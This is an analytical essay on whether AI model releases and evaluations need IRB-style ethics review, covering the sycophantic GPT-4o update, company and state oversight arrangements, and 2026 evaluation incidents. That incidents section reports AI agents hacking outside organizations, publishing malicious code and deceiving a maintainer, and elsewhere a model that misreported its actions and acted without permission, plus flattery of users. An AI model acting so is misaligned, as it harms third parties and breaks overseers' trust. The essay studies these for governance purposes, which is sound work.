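The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first statement short on detail. He welcomed the longer account of May 2, which he compared to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug" (Willison (2025)). The comparison fairly credits OpenAI's openness, but unlike an outage, such a bug can affect people after it is fixed, because someone who made an impulsive decision because a chatbot encouraged it may have to live with the result.

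### When users became experimental subjects

The A/B test was an experiment because OpenAI gave some users a different model to see how they would respond. Those users probably hadn't volunteered, since OpenAI later promised to add an "opt-in" testing phase in some cases. OpenAI had also collected user ratings for training. Unlike the test, this didn't change what those users saw, but it helped shape a model that affected many others.

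The full rollout wasn't an experiment in Hansson's sense. OpenAI launched the update because it thought the new version was better, and it kept no comparison group that would have allowed it to measure the effects properly. In van de Poel's sense the rollout was an experiment, because nobody had enough experience with the new behavior to know what it would do to people. His conditions help to separate what OpenAI did well from what it did badly:

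| Condition | The April update |
|---|---|
| Learn about risks by other means first | Partly met: many tests, but none for sycophancy |
| Monitor the results | Met: OpenAI watched usage and feedback from the start |
| Be able and willing to stop | Met: the rollback began three days after the rollout ended |
| Expand in deliberate steps | Barely met: a small test, then everyone within two days |
| Tell people | Not met: no advance announcement |
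| Get democratic approval | Not met: the company decided alone |
| Make harm reversible or compensate for it | Partly met: OpenAI could restore the model but not undo decisions users had made |

Users didn't show the A/B illusion in this case. They complained about the rollout, not the test, which most had no reason to know about. The facts partly support Meyer's defense of testing. The test exposed far fewer people to the update than the rollout did, and those people would have received it anyway without the test.

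But her argument assumes that the test helps the company choose the better version. OpenAI's test tracked whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. The good result gave OpenAI a reason to overrule its own testers. Without the A/B test, their doubts might have counted for more. A test that measures the wrong thing can therefore be worse than no test, because it makes a bad decision look well supported.

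This is a reason to improve such tests rather than abandon them. OpenAI could have checked how often each version endorsed a harmful plan, and run the test long enough to see whether users still valued the advice later. It has since said it will block a launch over problems like deception or personality even when A/B results look good. Meyer's argument also covers only low-risk tests, and changing how a chatbot answers angry or confused people isn't obviously low-risk.

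### What counts as radically new in a model

The Belmont Report asks for early formal study only of radically new procedures. The size of the technical change is a poor guide to which AI releases should count as radically new. The April update was one of a series of routine improvements, and OpenAI concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". But if every launch counted as radically new, developers would need a formal study even to correct a minor fault.

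A more useful criterion is whether experience with earlier versions shows how the new one is likely to affect people. It mostly does when a model writes slightly better code for the same programmers, but developers can learn much less from it about a chatbot that begins to remember users' lives over many months, speaks in an affectionate voice, or spends their money without asking first.

How people use a model can also change without a launch. By 2025 many people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, though OpenAI hadn't introduced this as a new product. Levine's category of nonvalidated practice, which includes familiar treatments that nobody has properly tested, describes this better than "radically new".

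*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a criterion for schools based on how much the software does by itself. On a scale of six levels of automation, it only recommends step-by-step testing at the lower levels, where a teacher stays in control, but would require it from level 4, where the teacher sometimes leaves oversight to the software. This criterion is easy to apply and keeps simple tools free of paperwork, but it would miss the April update, because a chatbot that only talks can still do harm through flattery.

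### What a formal study could look like

Dekker, van de Poel and their colleagues turn the sixteen conditions into a sequence. Researchers first ask teachers, students and others what effects they hope for and fear. Next they try a prototype on a few people in a controlled setting, then run larger field experiments with representative groups. Before starting, they register their reasons for expecting a benefit and their rules for stopping. They look for side effects, such as students coming to depend on the software, as well as the intended result. If early stages reveal a serious risk such as dependence, an ethics committee can refer the decision to a public committee.

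OpenAI could have studied the April update by randomly assigning a few thousand consenting adults to the old or the new version for a month. Independent raters who didn't know which version they were reading could have judged how each version answered people who described a delusion or a reckless plan. OpenAI could have agreed in advance to stop if the new version did much worse. The 28-day trial it ran with MIT shows it can recruit volunteers for this kind of study.

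Volunteers in such a study may confide less than ordinary users do because they know that researchers are watching. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and delaying each by a month for a study would also have held back real improvements. It would make sense to save full trials for changes whose effects can't be judged from experience and to use quicker tests for the rest. Sycophancy is partly a property of the model's answers, so a good automated test might have caught this problem without involving users.

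### Where the medical analogy fails

In medicine, the best justification for giving a patient an untested treatment is that the patient has no good alternative and the doctor can stop if things go badly. OpenAI had no such justification for releasing a new version of GPT-4o to everyone on the same weekend. Nobody's health depended on getting it right away, and the company couldn't watch each user for signs of harm, so the case for testing first was stronger than it often is in medicine.

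Medical researchers can also usually compare a new treatment with a standard one. Developers can compare an updated model with the previous version, but that version may itself be largely untested, and they replace it every few months. A new kind of product may have no suitable comparison. A person who confides in a chatbot might otherwise have talked to a friend, seen a therapist or told nobody, and the chatbot could be better than one of these and worse than another. A drug also has a stated purpose, so researchers know what to measure, whereas people use the same chatbot for tax forms, homework and grief.

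Some effects are too rare for a trial to detect. If a new version caused serious harm to one user in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 people would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases. Among 500 million users, it would harm about 5,000. Researchers would need roughly 300,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and they might not realize that the model had caused it. Drug regulators have the same problem, so they keep watching for harms after approval. Developers can do this too, and can withdraw a model from everyone within a day, much faster than a drug can be recalled.

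Other effects don't exist until a technology is widespread. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, asks why nobody demanded ten years of trials before Apple launched the iPhone, as regulators would for a revolutionary cancer drug. A trial of a few thousand early iPhones couldn't have shown what happens when nearly everyone has one. Giving a chatbot to a few students in each school would reveal little about how teachers will set homework once every student has it. Researchers could learn more by giving it to all the students in some schools and none in others. They couldn't study its effect on a national job market this way, because workers in different places compete with one another and employers can move work from one place to another.

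## People put at risk who are not research subjects

A study can harm people who never take part in it. A volunteer who receives an experimental treatment carried by a live virus might pass the virus to her husband, who never signed a consent form. The Common Rule gives him little protection, because nearly all its safeguards are for subjects.

### The long-range-effects clause

Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), an IRB must weigh a study's risks against its benefits, but in assessing those risks it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

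This limit stops a board from rejecting a study of welfare payments because the results might lead to cuts. But it also makes the comparison of risks and benefits lopsided. Suppose researchers test ways of making a chatbot more persuasive on 200 volunteers. The board can count the value of the findings in the study's favor, but it can't consider the risk that someone will later use them to defraud pensioners.

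Review boards must weigh risks to the fetus in research on pregnant women, and institutions must report unexpected problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". Otherwise, the regulation does not require boards to reduce risks to people who are not subjects, but it does not forbid them to do so.

### SACHRP's advice on non-subjects

OHRP summarized its workshop on this gap in *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). In March 2022, SACHRP, the committee that then advised the head of HHS, recommended that boards try to minimize risks to outsiders as well as subjects. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (SACHRP, 2022) defines non-subjects as living people who face a risk from research, or probably will, but don't meet the regulatory definition of a human subject. They include subjects' families and sexual partners, research staff, and neighbors. In one of its examples,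 the residents of a dormitory have agreed to test recycled wastewater, but their visitors haven't.

The US government has sometimes accepted responsibility for people whom research put at risk but who were not its subjects. Beginning in 1975, it made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study. The Belmont Report mentions risks to subjects' families and to society at large, though it gives special weight to the subjects.

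SACHRP wanted to keep this duty narrow, partly because critics already accused IRBs of taking on too much. It advised boards to consider only risks greater than minimal, and to ask how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is and how directly the research would cause it. If a subject infects a relative, the research has caused the illness directly. If the relative then reacts badly to an unusual treatment for that illness, the reaction is too remote for the board to consider.

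The test of directness is hard to apply consistently. SACHRP listed trouble getting life insurance among the possible harms of a genetic study of dementia, but it considered the loss of life insurance too remote when a study of teenage suicides reveals which families were affected. It also called the long-range-effects clause a useful boundary because the clause keeps boards from speculating about distant consequences.

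### Group harm from AI

Seven months later, SACHRP's recommendations on AI were more critical of that boundary. SACHRP worried that profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias could harm groups. For example, a bank might train a model on old loan records and then refuse applicants who resemble borrowers who defaulted. The applicants weren't in the records, so they aren't research subjects, and removing the borrowers' names doesn't protect them.

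SACHRP expected most IRBs to conclude that the clause prevents them from protecting people against this kind of harm. It noted a similar imbalance in the consent rules, which require investigators to describe benefits "to the subject or to others" but risks only to the subject. SACHRP thought this imbalance favors AI research, because the most important harms of that research fall on groups.

The two sets of advice are compatible. A board can consider the stigma that publishing a study might cause, but not what people later do with the findings. This distinction works better for a study of suicide than for an AI model, because most of a model's effects on outsiders come from its use.

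SACHRP recommended that HHS find ways to consult the groups that AI research affects and weigh the risks to them when deciding which projects to fund. It pointed out that Native American tribes, as sovereign communities, can adapt the Common Rule to their own values. Few other groups have comparable power.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Capability tests without human participants normally need no IRB review, but in 2026 several of them affected outsiders. Evaluators had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could solve hacking challenges.

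The most serious incident began at OpenAI in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also accessed an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

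Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, although its chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

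Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. In one case, they reached several hundred rows of production data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

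In tests of advanced models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents approached people directly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by deceiving and pressuring the project's maintainer, who refused to approve it. It also tried to deceive other people. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and worked with the software platform GitHub to notify the users the agent had dealt with. A second independent tester reported similar problems the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

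Meyer's defense of low-risk product tests doesn't apply to these evaluations, because the test may have put outsiders in more danger than the product would have. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what happened. Evaluators still have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they need to know what a model can do before deciding how to release it. But when they do, they need to make sure the model can't reach anyone outside the test.

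### Whether the maintainer was a human subject

The Common Rule probably would not have covered any of these tests, because AISI is a British body and the companies appear to have paid for their own evaluations. Even if it had, the people affected probably would not have counted as human subjects. The companies certainly would not have, because a human subject must be a living individual.

The open-source maintainer is the hardest case, because the agent's messages might count as an interaction with an investigator. The regulation defines an interaction as including "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject". But nobody at AISI contacted the maintainer or meant the agent to do so. The messages probably weren't an intervention for research purposes either, since AISI was studying the agents, and the agent contacted the maintainer to complete its task.

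A lawyer could answer that investigators often communicate through software. A university that used a chatbot to interview people would clearly be interacting with them. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and its staff later analyzed records that included the agent's dealings with the maintainer. This argument is reasonable but probably not good enough, because the university would be trying to learn about the people it interviewed, while AISI wasn't trying to learn about the maintainer. The argument would be much stronger if AISI went on to study people's replies to find out how easily agents can deceive them.

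Investigating the incident would not by itself make anyone a research subject. In SACHRP's view, collecting identifiable information about people solely to assess the risk they faced is generally not research. The same probably applies to any personal information in the data that agents took from companies, if the evaluators used it only to work out what had happened and whom to warn.

Treating the maintainer as a research subject wouldn't have helped much, since AISI couldn't have asked for consent to an approach it hadn't planned. SACHRP's advice on non-subjects is more useful here. The risk was greater than minimal, the agents created it directly, and the people affected couldn't protect themselves because they didn't know about it.

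It is less clear whether the evaluators should have foreseen the danger. SACHRP accepted that people can't ordinarily predict a kind of harm that has never happened. But OpenAI staff had seen an agent with unauthorized internet access in late May. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Since July 2026, evaluators can no longer reasonably call such harm unforeseeable.

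SACHRP's advice still leaves a large gap, because it was written for boards that review research on human subjects. A cyber evaluation without human subjects never reaches such a board. Outsiders might therefore get some protection if a test also recruited a few volunteers, but none otherwise. Many universities have separate committees for radiation and hazardous biological material, which can consider the danger to outsiders even if a study has no human subjects.

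### Consent when everyone is at risk

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Some researchers fear that a much more capable model could escape human control and kill a large part or all of humanity. Almost none of the victims would have been subjects of the work that produced the model.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that building such systems is an unethical experiment on all of humanity. The argument, with the rule on waivers added, runs as follows:

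1. Developers of frontier models expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe in order to find out what more capable systems can do.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk in an experiment without their informed consent.
3. Developers can't ask eight billion people. Even if they could, nobody can explain or predict these systems well enough for the consent to be informed.
4. The usual way around consent is a waiver, but a waiver requires that the risk be minimal.
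5. Developing frontier models is therefore impermissible.

Even if we assume that frontier development is federally supported research, the Common Rule wouldn't require consent from most of the people at risk, because investigators need consent only from human subjects. A review board might also decide that it couldn't consider the danger, because under the rule, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in research. If someone later used the findings to build a model that caused a disaster, that would look like such an effect. But a disaster that a model caused during the study itself would be a direct effect, and on SACHRP's advice the board should consider it.

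The moral argument doesn't depend on these definitions, but it does depend on the size of the risk. Yampolskiy thinks catastrophe is almost certain, and if he is right, the risk is clearly not minimal. Suppose instead that a project had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk would be about the same as from driving a few hundred miles, which might count as minimal because it is a risk of daily life. But the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, and humanity could go extinct. The minimal-risk standard is based on the danger to each subject, so it can't distinguish this project from one that exposed a single volunteer to the same odds.

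Requiring consent from everyone would let one person veto any risky technology, a problem that led van de Poel to prefer democratic approval. Stopping AI development could also cause serious harm. For example, it could delay a treatment for a fatal disease, and the patients who died waiting wouldn't have consented to the delay.

The main reply to Yampolskiy is that political decisions are the proper way for a society to authorize public risks. Legislatures decide how much pollution factories may emit and how fast people may drive, and those who lose the vote still have to live with the result. Research regulators have likewise treated some dangers to outsiders as a matter for public oversight. In 1974 the NIH created a national committee to review research that combined DNA from different organisms. Australia's national research guidelines address transplanting animal tissue into people,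 which could spread a new disease. The guidelines, as quoted by SACHRP, require ethics committees to consider unknown risks to public safety, including "the potential for catastrophic harm", and whether the research should go ahead at all.

SACHRP thought, in its advice on AI, that harms extending well beyond one institution "would be better addressed at a federal level". It was mostly discussing bias and inequity, not human extinction, but its argument is even stronger for a danger that no single university or company could contain.

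A legislature that has never considered whether companies may impose a particular risk on the public has not authorized that risk. A national legislature also can't speak for people in other countries, who would be just as exposed to a global catastrophe but have no vote. Even official approval doesn't make everything permissible, since a government agency ran the Tuskegee study. Legislators who approved a risk of global catastrophe would share that risk, unlike the officials behind Tuskegee. Sharing the risk is a safeguard against exploitation, but it wouldn't help if the legislators badly underestimated the danger.

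## What review AI releases receive, and proposals for more

Developers now review models under written policies, outside organizations test some of them, and governments have begun to require reports. Linnet Taylor's claim in Issues in Science and Technology that generative AI has no formal mechanism for considering harm is therefore out of date. Whether these measures amount to ethics review depends on how they compare with the work of an IRB.

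The table compares the main arrangements in late 2026 on five features of an IRB's review.

| Arrangement | Before the activity? | Independent? | Power to refuse? | Consent? | Continuing oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Yes | Partly | Yes | Usually | Yes, lighter for low-risk studies |
| Company safety policies and system cards | Yes | No | Yes, but the company decides | No | Yes, by the company |
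| Outside evaluators, including embedded ones | Partly: no release has to wait for them | Partly: the company agrees the scope and access | No | No | Partly: pilots last weeks or months |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Yes | No | Yes, for each senior reviewer | No | Yes, during training |
| Illinois law, in stages from 2027 | A company report by the day of release | Only the yearly audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
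| European Commission | No approval needed | Yes | Only by restricting or recalling a model | No | Yes |

### Decisions inside the companies

In a frontier safety policy, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer usually publishes the test results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies. All three policies set conditions for halting development, but each company wrote its own policy and can change it.

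AI companies' own employees and directors review releases. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reported to the company's leaders and a committee of its board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from isolated training to use by employees, and another before its public release. The advisory group "may" examine these decisions, so it apparently doesn't have to examine every one.

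These reviews can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. In April 2025, the company had launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, so the Astra decision looks like an improvement. But the people who decide still work for the company, which loses money by waiting. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of a pause in training in September 2026 as a reason for common standards.

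OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyze than an aircraft.

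*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews training runs. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This veto is stricter than an IRB's majority vote. But the reviewers include the chief scientist and the head or a vice president of research, whose main job is to produce better models. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, also points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not release.

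### Outside assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four of them on November 16:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to evade human control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
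- Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The access is much narrower than an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team speaks to. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

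In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes terms that protect Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

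These rights help an assessor report to the public, but an IRB can withhold approval until an investigator answers its questions. If a company refuses to answer, an assessor can only tell the public that it refused. OpenAI and Transluce hope to run a second assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results affect release decisions. That would come closer to reviewing a release, though Transluce still couldn't stop one.

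### Audits in Illinois and recalls in Europe

The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. From January 2027, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. From 2028, they must also hire an outside auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York do not require such audits.

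The audit has better safeguards for independence than OpenAI's pilots. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs. But the audit mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and the safety policy it wrote for itself. An unfavorable audit doesn't block a release. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is little for a company with billions in revenue.

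The Act doesn't count giving a model to others as a release if the main purpose is for them to research, develop or evaluate it. This reverses the Common Rule's approach, because ordinary use triggers the report and research may not. The exclusion removes a reason to skip testing, but it might also let a company give an early version to many testers without reporting on it first.

The European Commission has more power over the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are serious risks on a European scale. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need its approval before releasing a model, so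 millions of people may already be using one by the time the Commission acts.

Several American proposals would apply controls earlier. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked for independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment. On November 30 OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each agreed threshold of capability. One proposed measure of capability is how well a model predicts text. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that the November proposal leaves enforcement open and that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. Unless an independent body decided when a model could pass, a gate would not give the public anything like an IRB's power to refuse.

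### Individual harm and consent

An IRB considers what might happen to each person in a study, while most reviews of frontier AI look for disasters. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escapes control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers catastrophic and systemic risks. A chatbot that encouraged thousands of lonely people to quit their medication, one at a time, would probably not meet the Illinois definition, although any IRB would worry about it. OpenAI now checks its models for flattery, but it does so as a matter of company policy.

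No arrangement in the table requires consent from the people a release affects. The omission is understandable for the public as a whole, but harder to excuse for existing users. A company could tell users before it changes the personality of a chatbot they confide in, and let them keep the old version for a while.

### Review boards for companies

*Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013) suggested a version of the IRB for businesses a year before Facebook's emotion study became public. The Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department or industry would commission a new statement of principles modeled on the Belmont Report. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with varied training, including law and engineering. Calo thought university-style review would be wrong for companies because they have to move quickly and protect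 trade secrets.

The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and look harder at the rest. Calo's example of a suspicious project is a study of how many commercials moviegoers will sit through before they demand a refund. He thought companies would gain by avoiding scandals, and that the FTC might offer some legal protection to companies whose boards were robust and transparent enough. He also expected companies to try to game the system.

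Sorting projects by who is meant to benefit would catch a gambling site that tests how to keep people betting, but it would be less effective against honest mistakes. OpenAI believed the April 2025 update was better for users, so a board following Calo's rule might have approved it.

Facebook built something similar after the outcry over its emotion study. In October 2014 it announced that research on deeply personal subjects such as emotions, or on particular groups of people, would get extra review before it began. The panel consisted of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. In 2016 two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, explained that trained managers decided which proposals needed the fuller review. The emotion study would probably have needed it. But employees decided both which proposals were sensitive and whether to approve them,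 and the public couldn't read their decisions. The process also covered only research, so a change to the News Feed that nobody planned to study didn't have to go through it.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford tried a different approach for its own AI research. Researchers who apply to certain grant programs must submit a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The university releases the money only when the review is complete. The panel considers the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes from IRB review, and it also reviews projects with no human subjects.

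Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the system, reported in 2021 that it handled 41 proposals in its first year. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to use it again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to include more of the people affected, misuse, and unrepresentative data.

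This is encouraging, because researchers often resent ethics paperwork. But only a few dozen researchers took part, and they had reason to be polite about a system their own university ran. Their answers also can't show that the changes prevented any harm. The approach relies on the grant as an incentive, so a company that pays for its own work would need a different one, such as a rule that a team gets no computing time until a panel has finished its review.

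### Mandatory review or ethics training

Mollen proposes two remedies, mandatory review and ethics training. Review would give governments a checkpoint where they can ask whether a test will benefit the public. It would also cost regulators money, and researchers may struggle to meet consent requirements when they don't know who will encounter a system. Training could include role-playing, discussions during a project, and non-binding advice from an independent board. As an example, he cites a Dutch government tool that guides developers through a structured conversation about human rights.

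Training might have led OpenAI to take its testers' doubts about the April 2025 update more seriously. But when a company profits from ignoring a warning, protection has to come mainly from mandatory review.

### Which proposals meet the objections

Critics doubt that boards designed to review individual studies can judge risks to society. Stanford's panel is the best answer, because its members come from several fields and ask directly about those risks. Mollen cites a related proposal by Anaïs Resseguier and Fabienne Ufert to widen research ethics to cover communities and the environment, and to extend review from the research to the deployed system. A faculty panel can ask for precautions, but it has no political authority to accept a risk of catastrophe on everyone's behalf.

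In-house boards also lack independence, which is the main weakness of Facebook's process. Calo's boards would have the same weakness unless the FTC checked them before offering legal protection. Adding an outside member, as federal rules require of every IRB, would help a little, but much less than mandatory review by a public authority. Illinois's ban on financial ties between auditor and developer would be worth copying in any system.

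The most difficult objection is that review may discourage testing while leaving untested releases unreviewed. Facebook's process has this flaw, as does mandatory review limited to real-world research, including the EU's rules for tests on job applicants. Stanford's system mostly avoids it because the panel reviews a project whether or not it involves an experiment on people. Training doesn't discourage testing either, but it can't require any. The Illinois report and the Commission's powers apply to models that companies make available, so a developer can't escape them by testing less.

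Review tied to release would need a quick way to separate minor changes from serious ones, like the risk scores Public Health Ontario uses. A regulator could then require outside review for serious changes and speed up that review for developers who had already run a trial with consenting users, which would give companies a reason to test their models before releasing them.
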